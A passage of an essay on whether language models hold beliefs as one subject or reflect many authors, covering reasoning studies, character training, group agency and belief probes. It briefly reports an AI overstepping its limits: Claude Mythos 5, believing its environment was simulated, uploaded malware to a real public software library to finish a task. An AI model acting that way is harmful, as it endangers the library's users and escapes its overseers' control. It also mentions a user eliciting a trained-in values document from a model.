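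Shi found that the second step still worked. In most cases, the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" still produced an internal state closer to the one for the old country than to the one for Japan. When Shi replaced that state with the one the model has when it processes the word "Japan", accuracy in one of the models rose from 21–28% to about 55%. The model had learned to output "Japan" without being able to use the new country in further reasoning. A training method designed to correct this raised accuracy to 62–71% in the three models, higher than their accuracy on facts from their original training.

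Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion with a small model that they trained from scratch on symbols. The model could join two facts in a new combination if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, and otherwise it always failed. When they changed the design so that information passed through the same layers twice, the model succeeded in both cases. The failure therefore seems to come from how developers build and train models, not from the text having many authors.

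### Where the facts meet

Leading chatbots are much larger than most of the models in these experiments, and they usually reason in writing before they answer. Balesni and colleagues report that the gap between answers with and without written reasoning may be shrinking as models grow. But written reasoning is not completely reliable, and models can fail even with both facts in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises.

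These results suggest different answers for the weights and for a conversation. When a model can state p and "if p, then q" separately but cannot use them together, its weights resemble Anna and Ben before they have talked. A conversation in which the model has written both down and concluded q resembles Clara. That reasoning does not carry over to a second conversation. If we attribute knowledge of q at all, we should attribute it to the conversation that worked it out.

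A person who multiplies large numbers on paper has to write down intermediate results before she can use them, and we don't conclude that she is several people. So even if a model's written reasoning resembles Anna and Ben talking, it doesn't show that the model is still two people.

The hardest part of what Swanson did was noticing that two groups of papers, among a huge number, were related, and none of these experiments tests that. A question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse specifies which facts to combine. Asking a current model about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome would not be a good test either, because its training data probably includes text about Swanson. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before 1986 and ask it what might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, without mentioning fish oil.

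### The model as a library

The library that held both groups of papers in 1985 did not know that fish oil might help. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks language models are like libraries and printing presses, which she calls cultural technologies because they pass on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops this into a view called "bibliotechnism". On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so they are neither one thinker nor many.

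An obvious objection is that models, unlike libraries, write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald begin their answer with the example of a photocopier. If a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", a photocopy of her page also refers to the poet, even if the wind blew the page into the copier. The copy's meaning is *derivative*, because it comes from what the biographer wrote. If a program then replaces the name in her sentence with another from its files, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it has a meaning, which comes partly from the people who used the name and partly from the biographer's sentence.

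By contrast, if a program that printed single words at random happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would have a meaning but the sentence as a whole would not, any more than letters the wind had formed in sand would. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models are like the name-swapping program, because the sense in their output depends on the sense in their training text, and a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

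This explains how a model's statement that the speaker will be late can get its meaning from Anna and Ben, but not why the model produces that statement rather than an equally meaningful one that doesn't follow from what they wrote.

In a 2025 *Science* article, "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare models to markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, as well as to writing and print. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. A market price fits Swanson's problem better than a library does, because it combines what many traders know into something that no single trader knew, and nobody thinks the price has beliefs. But a bureaucracy is an organised group, and people do say that a ministry believes things, so calling models social technologies does not by itself rule out group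 belief.

### A new name for a new thing

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. But presumably no one had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" before, so the name can't have got its reference from an earlier author.

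In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and describes the picture using those names. No author could have referred to this picture, because it did not exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald did not test this systematically, but they expect models to succeed and ask what would follow.

A defender of the library view has to find a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

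- The human raters who helped to train the model might supply the intention. But base models, which have had no such training, also write text that seems meaningful, and they could probably invent names too.
- The developers might. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended every reading to stand for a temperature. But a team could build the same model only to calculate how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if its words then meant nothing.
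- The user might, by intending that whatever name the model chooses should refer to the person it describes. But if a program that generated prompts at random happened to produce the same request, the name would still seem to refer to someone.
- The reader might, if words mean what readers take them to mean. But a reader could understand letters in the sand equally well, so this theory has to explain why they mean nothing when the wind made them.

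They find the reader the most promising candidate, but the case for the user also seems better than they allow. In their example, a user did ask for the name. If the prompt is random, someone who holds the library view can deny that the name refers to anybody.

Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Attributing this intention also lets us predict how the model will answer further questions about her. For an interpretationist, the example is therefore evidence that models have intentions. They add that having intentions would not make models especially intelligent, since rabbits and spiders have beliefs and intentions too.

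The Marion Starlight example is weaker than it looks. Much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. As in the game of twenty questions, the name may not have referred to anyone in particular when the model wrote it. Researchers could check by asking the model many times, from the same point in the conversation, who Marion Starlight is. The picture avoids this problem because the thing with the new name is on the page.

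If there is an intention in the picture case, it belongs to one conversation, or to the character speaking in it. It can't belong to the people who wrote the training text, because they never saw the picture. It can't easily belong to the weights either, since in the next conversation the model will use the same name for something else or not use it at all. The natural comparison is with one person who makes up a name and sticks to it, though the words of the description can still come from many writers.

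### Knowledge that belongs to a community

When we ask who knew about fish oil, we assume that knowledge normally belongs to individuals, which sociologists of science often deny. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe human knowledge as a collective achievement of societies and smaller groups. On their view, a physicist knows what she knows largely because she belongs to a community of physicists.

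Much of what such a community knows is never written down, or is written down only later. Collins and Thorne give the example of an early type of laser. Scientists who built it from circuit diagrams put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. A builder could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked, but a model that had read only the diagrams could not have learned to use it.

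Communities also know what to ignore. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of building their detectors. One said it was professionally done, but they all decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper's style and citations looked wrong to them. According to Collins and Thorne, scientists learn to make such judgments mostly by talking to other experts, and models have no access to those conversations.

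They tested their view with a variant of the game-show problem, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another that holds a goat, and switching to the third box doubles the chance of winning a car. In their version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried recommended switching. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Such a survivor should keep the first box, which holds a goat two times out of three, or take the open box if the rules allow it.

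The contrast is striking, but the human sample is tiny. Collins and Thorne had 14 replies and excluded four, two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the solution to the original problem. The people were better at seeing what the contestant might want, but two of the remaining ten wrongly put the chances at 50:50, so they were not always better at working out how to get it.

Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to become cleverer mainly because people write down the solutions to more problems. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, so the contestant could see the car, but it later succeeded. They think it had picked up online discussion of the puzzle or that developers had corrected it by hand. But Collins also tried a version with ordinary doors, in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT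 handled it perfectly. They admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". They also expect models to solve the apocalypse problem once people have discussed it, so after that only success on new, unpublished puzzles could count against their conclusion.

If an expert's knowledge depends on her membership of a community, as Collins and Thorne argue, then comparing a model to her already means comparing it to someone who draws on many people. Unlike the model, she has trained with those people and they can correct her. On this account a model is more like a very well-read outsider, though Collins and Thorne accept that models are becoming better than people at the work of librarians.

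### What would justify the answer

Suppose a model generates the sentence "Fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome," and the sentence is true. Philosophers have traditionally said that a true belief is knowledge only if it is also justified. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) argues that models never meet this condition, because they have none of the means people use to check claims, such as reasoning from principles or looking at the world. It concludes that even their true statements are true only by accident.

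Knowing something doesn't require having checked it oneself. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia read it somewhere or heard it from someone, and never checked. They aren't right by accident, because their sources had good reason to know, and the same is true of a model trained on those sources.

People disagree about when we may rely on what others tell us. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, gives the example of a woman who hears that the main road is closed. Everyone agrees that she is justified in believing this if she hears it from a friend who has always been truthful. But if she hears it from a new neighbour she knows nothing about, reductionists say she needs some positive reason to think him reliable, while anti-reductionists say she may believe him unless she has a reason not to.

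This applies both to what a model learns from the people whose writing it is trained on and to what a user learns from the model. In ordinary pre-training, a model takes in people's writing as hearsay, so a reductionist would say that what it learns is unjustified. An anti-reductionist could be more generous. DuVall argues that a model can count as a credible expert in some circumstances, but that believing a claim merely because a model produced it is not justified on any of the main theories. A user therefore needs evidence that the model is reliable on the kind of question she is asking.

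Answers assembled this way vary a great deal in reliability. The Decoder's *LLMs are 'consensus machines' similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study finds* reports a test by Jim Waldo and Soline Boussard, who think that models in effect give the most common answer in their training text. Over several weeks, they asked models questions ranging from the familiar to the obscure and controversial. The models usually did well where there was broad agreement, for example on famous quotations from Barack Obama. On specialised subjects such as ferroelectricity, a property of certain crystals, they often made up references. ChatGPT-4 frequently named groups of scientists who had published together but had not written the paper it cited.

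Those models are now old, and the percentages would surely be different today. But the invented references still don't fit the idea that a model summarizes consensus. No author had ever cited those papers, so the references didn't reflect anyone's view, let alone the majority's. They don't fit the library comparison well either, since every book in a library has an author. Like the sentence about Obama's birth in 1564, they are meaningful and made of borrowed parts, but they don't pass on anyone's knowledge.

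Nobody holds a conclusion like Swanson's at first, so the agreement among writers that makes models reliable on familiar subjects can't support it. Only the steps that lead to it can justify it. If two steps each have an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 81%. A user who gets such an answer should ask for the sources of each step and read them to check that they exist and match the model's description of them.

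### Passing on a truth and understanding it

In a well-known story, the physicist Max Planck gave the same lecture so often that his chauffeur learned it by heart and delivered it one evening in his place. When a professor in the audience asked a difficult question, the chauffeur replied that it was so easy he would let his own chauffeur answer it. Anyone who believed the lecture would have believed the truth, even though the man giving it did not understand why any of it was true.

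Follow-up questions test understanding better than the lecture does. Someone who understands why fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome can say that another substance with the same effect on blood might help too, and that the argument doesn't apply to a patient whose blood is no more viscous than usual. The models Shi trained were like the chauffeur, since they could report the woman's new citizenship but usually couldn't answer questions about what followed from it. They used older facts better, so we should not expect one verdict on understanding to cover everything a model can output.

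DuVall distinguishes two accounts of how a group can understand something. On the "deflationary" account, a group understands something if most or all of its members do. On the "inflationary" account, the group's understanding doesn't depend only on what each member understands. This second account might fit a research team whose members each understand part of a result and rely on each other for the rest. DuVall argues that a model can't contribute to a group's understanding on either account, because it doesn't understand anything itself and can't recognise that it depends on others.

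This may be a good reason not to count a model as a member of the team. But a team may understand a disease only because it has a microscope, which is not a member either. DuVall accepts that models can support an individual's understanding as tools. If a model points a doctor to the two groups of papers and she reads them, checks them and sees how they fit together, she knows why fish oil is worth trying. She meets the ordinary standard for one person, even if the model does not.

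## An assistant trained to speak in one voice

A doctor who reads both groups of papers about fish oil can form one view of her own from many people's findings. Developers also try to give an assistant a single point of view, partly through *character training*, the part of post-training that shapes its manner and apparent values. If this works, we might compare an assistant to one person, or to a court that speaks for all its judges, even if a base model is more like a crowd.

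### How developers train a character

Some developers publish a description of the character they want their assistant to have, and writing it can take a large group of people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that the document is 84 pages long and that Anthropic consulted outsiders about it, including legal scholars, a California judge and a Vatican official. Microsoft published its own code of conduct for AI in September 2026.

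Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* rather than just showing it to the model before each conversation. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its own values that was not in its hidden preamble. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the text in training. The published version has over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times as many as that model's preamble. In the current version, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on Claude's character, but adds that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. So even one company's models need not all share a character.

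Developers have not disclosed their full methods for training an assistant's character, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version in *Open Character Training*. They used three small models and 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one, and trained each model in three steps.

1. They wrote about ten statements in the first person for each character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
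2. They gave these statements to a larger "teacher" model and had it answer a set of prompts in character. The smaller model answered the same prompts without the statements. They then trained it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
3. They had the smaller model write 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia entry on its own beliefs, and hold 2,000 conversations with itself. They trained it further on the results.

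To measure the effect, the researchers repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which it had chosen, and had another AI model guess the choice. After 25,000 choices, they could rank about 150 traits by how much the model favoured them. The three models they tested came from different developers, and before training their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After training for the loving character, the correlation was 0.87, so the models now favoured much the same traits.

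The characters also persisted when a conversation began with an answer from the original, untrained model. Maiya and colleagues had a trained model continue such conversations, then tested whether a classifier could identify the character from the continuation alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 for the fully trained models and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had skipped the third step.

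These results come from small models, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using AI models as judges may introduce bias. They also say that this kind of training changes manner more than content. When they asked one model where to buy steroids, its sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all declined to help, each in its own style. A model with a consistent manner may still express inconsistent opinions.

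### How a court avoids contradicting itself

An organised group also has to turn several people's opinions into one position. According to Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), an agent of any kind represents how things are, has aims, and acts on its representations to achieve those aims. Their example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. An agent must also be rational enough. Its representations should respond to the evidence and fit together, and its actions should serve its aims. A group agent is a group whose members are organised so that the group as a whole meets these conditions.

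The discursive dilemma makes it hard for a group's views to be consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, she does if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did she do what it forbade? | Does she owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
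| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the court adopted the majority's answer to all three questions, it would contradict itself. Under a *premise-based procedure*, the judges vote only on the contract and on what the defendant did, and the court derives its verdict from the results. It finds that she owes damages, although two of the three judges think she does not. The court could instead vote only on the damages and reach the opposite verdict, but then it would have no agreed reasons to give her. The premise-based procedure avoids the contradiction by dropping the requirement in Dietrich and List's proof that a group settle each question using only people's opinions on that question.

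A company board faces the same problem when it decides related questions months apart. It can treat its earlier decisions as binding. If the three authors who disagreed about the tennis players were a board, they might decide in January that x is taller than y and in February that y is taller than z. In March they would have to put x above z, although two of the three would vote the other way. This keeps the board consistent, but its final ranking depends on where it starts, as in self-training. List and Pettit also describe a procedure in which members take a trial vote, check it against earlier decisions, and reconsider if the two conflict.

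### Whether post-training does the same

Training on preferences can make a model's answers steadier without making them any more consistent with each other. In a common version of this training, developers reward preferred answers but penalise the model for moving far from where it started. If the rewards for two answers differ by d, the ideal result is

new odds = old odds × e<sup>d/β</sup>

where a larger β means a stronger penalty for moving.

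The model in the tennis example says yes to each question with a probability of two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. If the raters share the majority's opinions and reward "yes" by 0.2 more than "no" each time, training with β at 0.1, the value Maiya and colleagues used, raises the odds to 2 × e², or about 15 to 1. The model then says yes about 94% of the time, and if we ask the three questions in separate conversations, it says yes to all of them about 82% of the time. It contradicted itself in a third of cases before this training, and now it does so in more than four fifths. The raters never compared the three answers, so nothing in the training linked them. Betz and Richardson's models, by contrast, trained on their own conclusions, which did link their answers.

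Training on written principles is closer to the premise-based procedure, because the developer settles some general principles and the model derives answers to particular cases from them. In a post about the new constitution, Anthropic says that it explains its reasons at length because this makes good values more likely to develop. Maiya and colleagues report possible evidence that models do derive answers this way. Their statements described only traits they wanted, but training also made the models avoid the opposite traits. For example, the loving character became less arrogant. They take this to mean that a model learns the intent of the statements as well as their literal content. However, the teacher's answers were presumably free of arrogance too, so the smaller models may only have copied them.

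Even if the assistant does derive its answers from premises, those premises come from the developer, not from a vote among the people whose writing the model learned from. At an event covered by the Harvard Gazette, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain noted that Anthropic doesn't claim to have a constitution in the lawyer's sense, one that comes from the governed. An assistant trained this way is therefore more like a new employee with a long policy manual than like a court.

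Assistants, like employees, don't always follow the manual. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, said at the same event that he could not promise Claude would follow the constitution "100 percent of the time". In one case, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the internet it was using was a simulation, and uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task. A model that applies good principles can still cause harm if it has a false belief about its situation. Principles about honesty or care also can't give an assistant one opinion on every question of fact, because they don't settle questions such as whether eggs are bad for the heart.

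An assistant that can run programs and search the web may meet List and Pettit's conditions for an agent at least as well as their robot. It keeps track of a task, pursues the goal it has been given and corrects some of its mistakes. But this doesn't make it a *group* agent. The people who wrote its training text never organised themselves, and its separate runs have no procedure for reaching a joint position unless somebody builds one. Claude is at most a spokesman for Anthropic, which is more like an organised group because it has members, procedures and an official position.

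### Four requirements for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) proposes looking for beliefs inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein think its behaviour alone is too limited a guide, since we can't learn its opinions by offering it money for good forecasts, as we can with people. Researchers instead train a *probe*, a small separate program that tries to tell from some of the model's internal numbers whether the model treats a sentence as true. The paper gives four requirements that the probe's findings should meet to some degree before we call them beliefs. Only some of these requirements presuppose a single believer.

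| Requirement | What researchers would check | Does it presuppose a single believer? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | whether the probe's results are mostly true on settled questions | no |
| Coherence | whether they fit together and survive rewording | yes for plain yes-or-no beliefs, no for degrees of belief |
| Uniformity | whether the same way of reading them works on every subject | no, it presupposes one way of storing truth |
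| Use | whether the model relies on them to decide what to write | it presupposes one user, which could be an organised group |

Accuracy on settled questions can't show whether a model has beliefs of its own or only tracks what most people believe, because most people are right on those questions. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe might have found "most Westerners believe this" instead of "this is true". In earlier work, they tested a probe that other researchers had trained only on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. So the probe had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

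They require coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as viewing the world in roughly one way. Yet they list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that could pass a test of coherence. It could pass a simple test, because if most people accept a sentence, most people don't accept its negation. But suppose 60% of a city's residents think a toll would reduce traffic, 60% think it would hurt shops, and only 20% think both. The majority accepts each claim but rejects their combination, which would be inconsistent in one person. Researchers could use sets of claims like these to check whether a probe had found the model's own beliefs or a record of what most people think.

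That check works only if the probe gives yes-or-no results. If it gives degrees of belief, then 60%, 60% and 20% satisfy the rules of probability, and the population passes the check. As with the simulated authors, when consistent people answer every question, the shares of them who say yes are always coherent. A probe could therefore show perfect coherence in a model that only recorded how many people held each view.

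Uniformity concerns whether a model represents truth in the same way across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein want it because we can't use a probe that works only for the locations of cities to find out what a model believes about job applicants. They accept that a less uniform model would still have beliefs in some sense, and they cite weak evidence that current models are not very uniform. In one study, the internal direction that marked truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. This difference doesn't suggest that the model contains two believers, since we count a person as one believer without requiring her brain to store all her beliefs in the same way.

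The strongest reason not to compare a model to a loose crowd is the requirement of use, which says that the system holding a belief must also act on it. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers would alter the model's internal state so that it no longer treated "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. If the model then recommended the newspaper, that would show it had been relying on that state. A majority view among strangers doesn't guide anyone's behaviour unless someone counts the votes and acts on the result. An organised group such as a ministry can still meet the requirement, because its view can guide what it does.

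All four requirements apply to a model at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how consistent its beliefs should be over time, though they suggest that it may be reasonable to demand stability within one conversation. A model could therefore meet every requirement in both conversations about eggs and still give opposite answers.

### Whether stated beliefs predict decisions

Smolin and Wilder tested something close to the requirement of use without looking inside the models. Besides the kidney patients, they used the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They gave nine models 500 cases from each area. For each case they asked for one numerical probability, two rougher judgments of likelihood and 13 decisions.

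Twelve of the decisions came in sets that shared a probability threshold. Suppose a bet wins two points if a patient has kidney disease and loses one point if she doesn't. Taking the bet gains points on average if the probability of disease is above one third. The same threshold applies if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, or if the instructions say to test anyone whose risk is at least one third. If a model puts the risk at 60% but refuses the bet, its decision doesn't match its stated belief.

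In Smolin and Wilder's formula, z is the number between 0 and 1 that represents the model's belief about a case, and it sets the chance that the model says yes to a decision:

log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b are fixed for each kind of decision and b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from a model's probability judgments alone and predicted its decisions, then did the reverse.

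For highly capable models, these predictions accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the withheld answers. The best models' stated probabilities alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all their other answers together. Adding a second number per case did not improve the predictions, though it might have if, say, a model's bets and its medical advice had reflected different opinions. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet. So the best models' stated beliefs predict what they decide, at least in single decisions on paper.

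A crowd could produce part of this pattern. If a different doctor answered each prompt about a patient, patients who looked sicker would get both higher probabilities and more recommendations for a test, so one number per patient, the average doctor's opinion, would predict much of the pattern in the answers. But if the doctors disagreed about who is at risk or how much risk justifies a test, the share recommending one would rise gradually with that number. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to switching from no to yes at one point, as a single doctor with a fixed threshold would. A group of doctors would do this only if they were very like-minded.

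The result does not show that all of a model's conversations can be treated as one believer. In the test with branched conversations, Smolin and Wilder gave two models 30 cases per area. They had the models reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Answers from one conversation helped predict answers from another, but they usually predicted other answers from the same conversation better.

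### The case for one subject

Goldstein and Levinstein begin their case for model minds with internal representations. They argue that models meet the main conditions of several theories of what makes an internal state represent something, such as carrying information about it or having the same structure. One well-known example, which Herrmann and Levinstein also cite, is a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could decode from its internal numbers which pieces were on which squares. Although the model had learned from many games, they decoded the current position in one game, not an average of earlier players' opinions. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

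Interpretationists such as Goldstein and Lederman can rely on those dispositions directly. For them, character training strengthens the case for a single subject, because one set of beliefs and desires then fits more conversations. A base model might need a new set for every text it continues. If an assistant refuses the same requests and gives the same advice to nearly everyone, one set is enough for most purposes, though not for a question like the one about eggs.

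*Deflating Deflationism* defends the more modest claim that we may attribute beliefs and desires to chatbots unless we find a good reason not to. The paper compares a chatbot to a pen-pal who has written to us for years. If the letters showed a coherent view of the world, we would think the writer had a mind without needing to meet her.

One objection to attributing beliefs to models is that they fail when a familiar task changes slightly. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son." The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Such a hasty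 answer is evidence of a shortcut, not of a lack of beliefs.

The pen-pal argument supports attributing a mind to something, but it doesn't settle how many minds there are. A committee could also write coherent letters if its members agreed on what to say. The argument favours one mind only if we add the premise that the model contains no committee, and that premise needs evidence like the Othello board or the sharp thresholds in decisions.

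### Karpathy's average data labeller

In November 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said that people who ask an AI something are talking to "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler" (quoted in Willison 2024). Companies pay data labellers to write and rate example answers for post-training. Karpathy was objecting to the suggestion that people should ask an AI how to run a government.

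Karpathy's remark replaces the millions of people who wrote a model's original training text with the much smaller number who worked on its post-training. His own example, though, is one person. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, he said that a user with a question about government might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" $10 to research it for half an hour. Mary would also have to follow the company's 100 pages of instructions on how to answer. If every labeller follows those instructions, their average answer on a controversial subject will mostly reflect the instructions. Karpathy gave this as the reason assistants so often call a question "debated". On such subjects, an assistant is again most like a spokesman, whose personal opinions hardly matter.

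Assistants could have beliefs even if Karpathy's remark is right. *Deflating Deflationism* argues that explaining what a model says by its training rules out explaining it by beliefs only if the two explanations compete. An assistant could have learned its opinion about eggs from labellers and still hold it. The remark is more useful as a warning about how far to trust an assistant's answers. If the labellers knew little about government, a model that imitates them has no special authority on the subject. The warning is weaker for medicine, since companies hire doctors to answer medical questions.

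Training methods have also changed. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) described training with automatically verifiable rewards as a major new stage. A model attempts a mathematical problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and successful attempts become more likely. Nobody has to write an example for the model to imitate, and Karpathy says that models develop their own ways of breaking problems into steps. Willison (2025) reports that nearly every major developer now offers "reasoning" models trained this way.

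An automatic check can also remove a contradiction that raters would reinforce. Suppose a program has the tennis players' measured heights, and x is the tallest and z the shortest. When the model must say whether z is taller than x, the program will reward "no", although two thirds of the authors would say yes. With the same difference in reward as before, the chance of a "yes" falls from 67% to about 21%, while the chance of each of the two correct answers rises to about 94%. The model's most likely answers no longer form a circle, because actual heights can't. They also no longer match the majority's opinions, and no labeller influenced them.

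So Karpathy's remark no longer fits what a model has learned about problems with checkable answers. It may still fit questions about how to run a government, which no program can mark. Even there, the labeller may now be another AI model, like the teacher Maiya and colleagues used, or a written principle may have more influence than any individual's judgment. Researchers inside a company could test this by asking its labellers, a sample of the public and its assistant the same new policy questions. They would need to ask the labellers twice, once with the company's instructions and once without. The remark would still hold if the assistant's answers matched the labellers' own opinions best, but not if they matched only the answers the labellers gave under instruction, since those would reflect the company's position.
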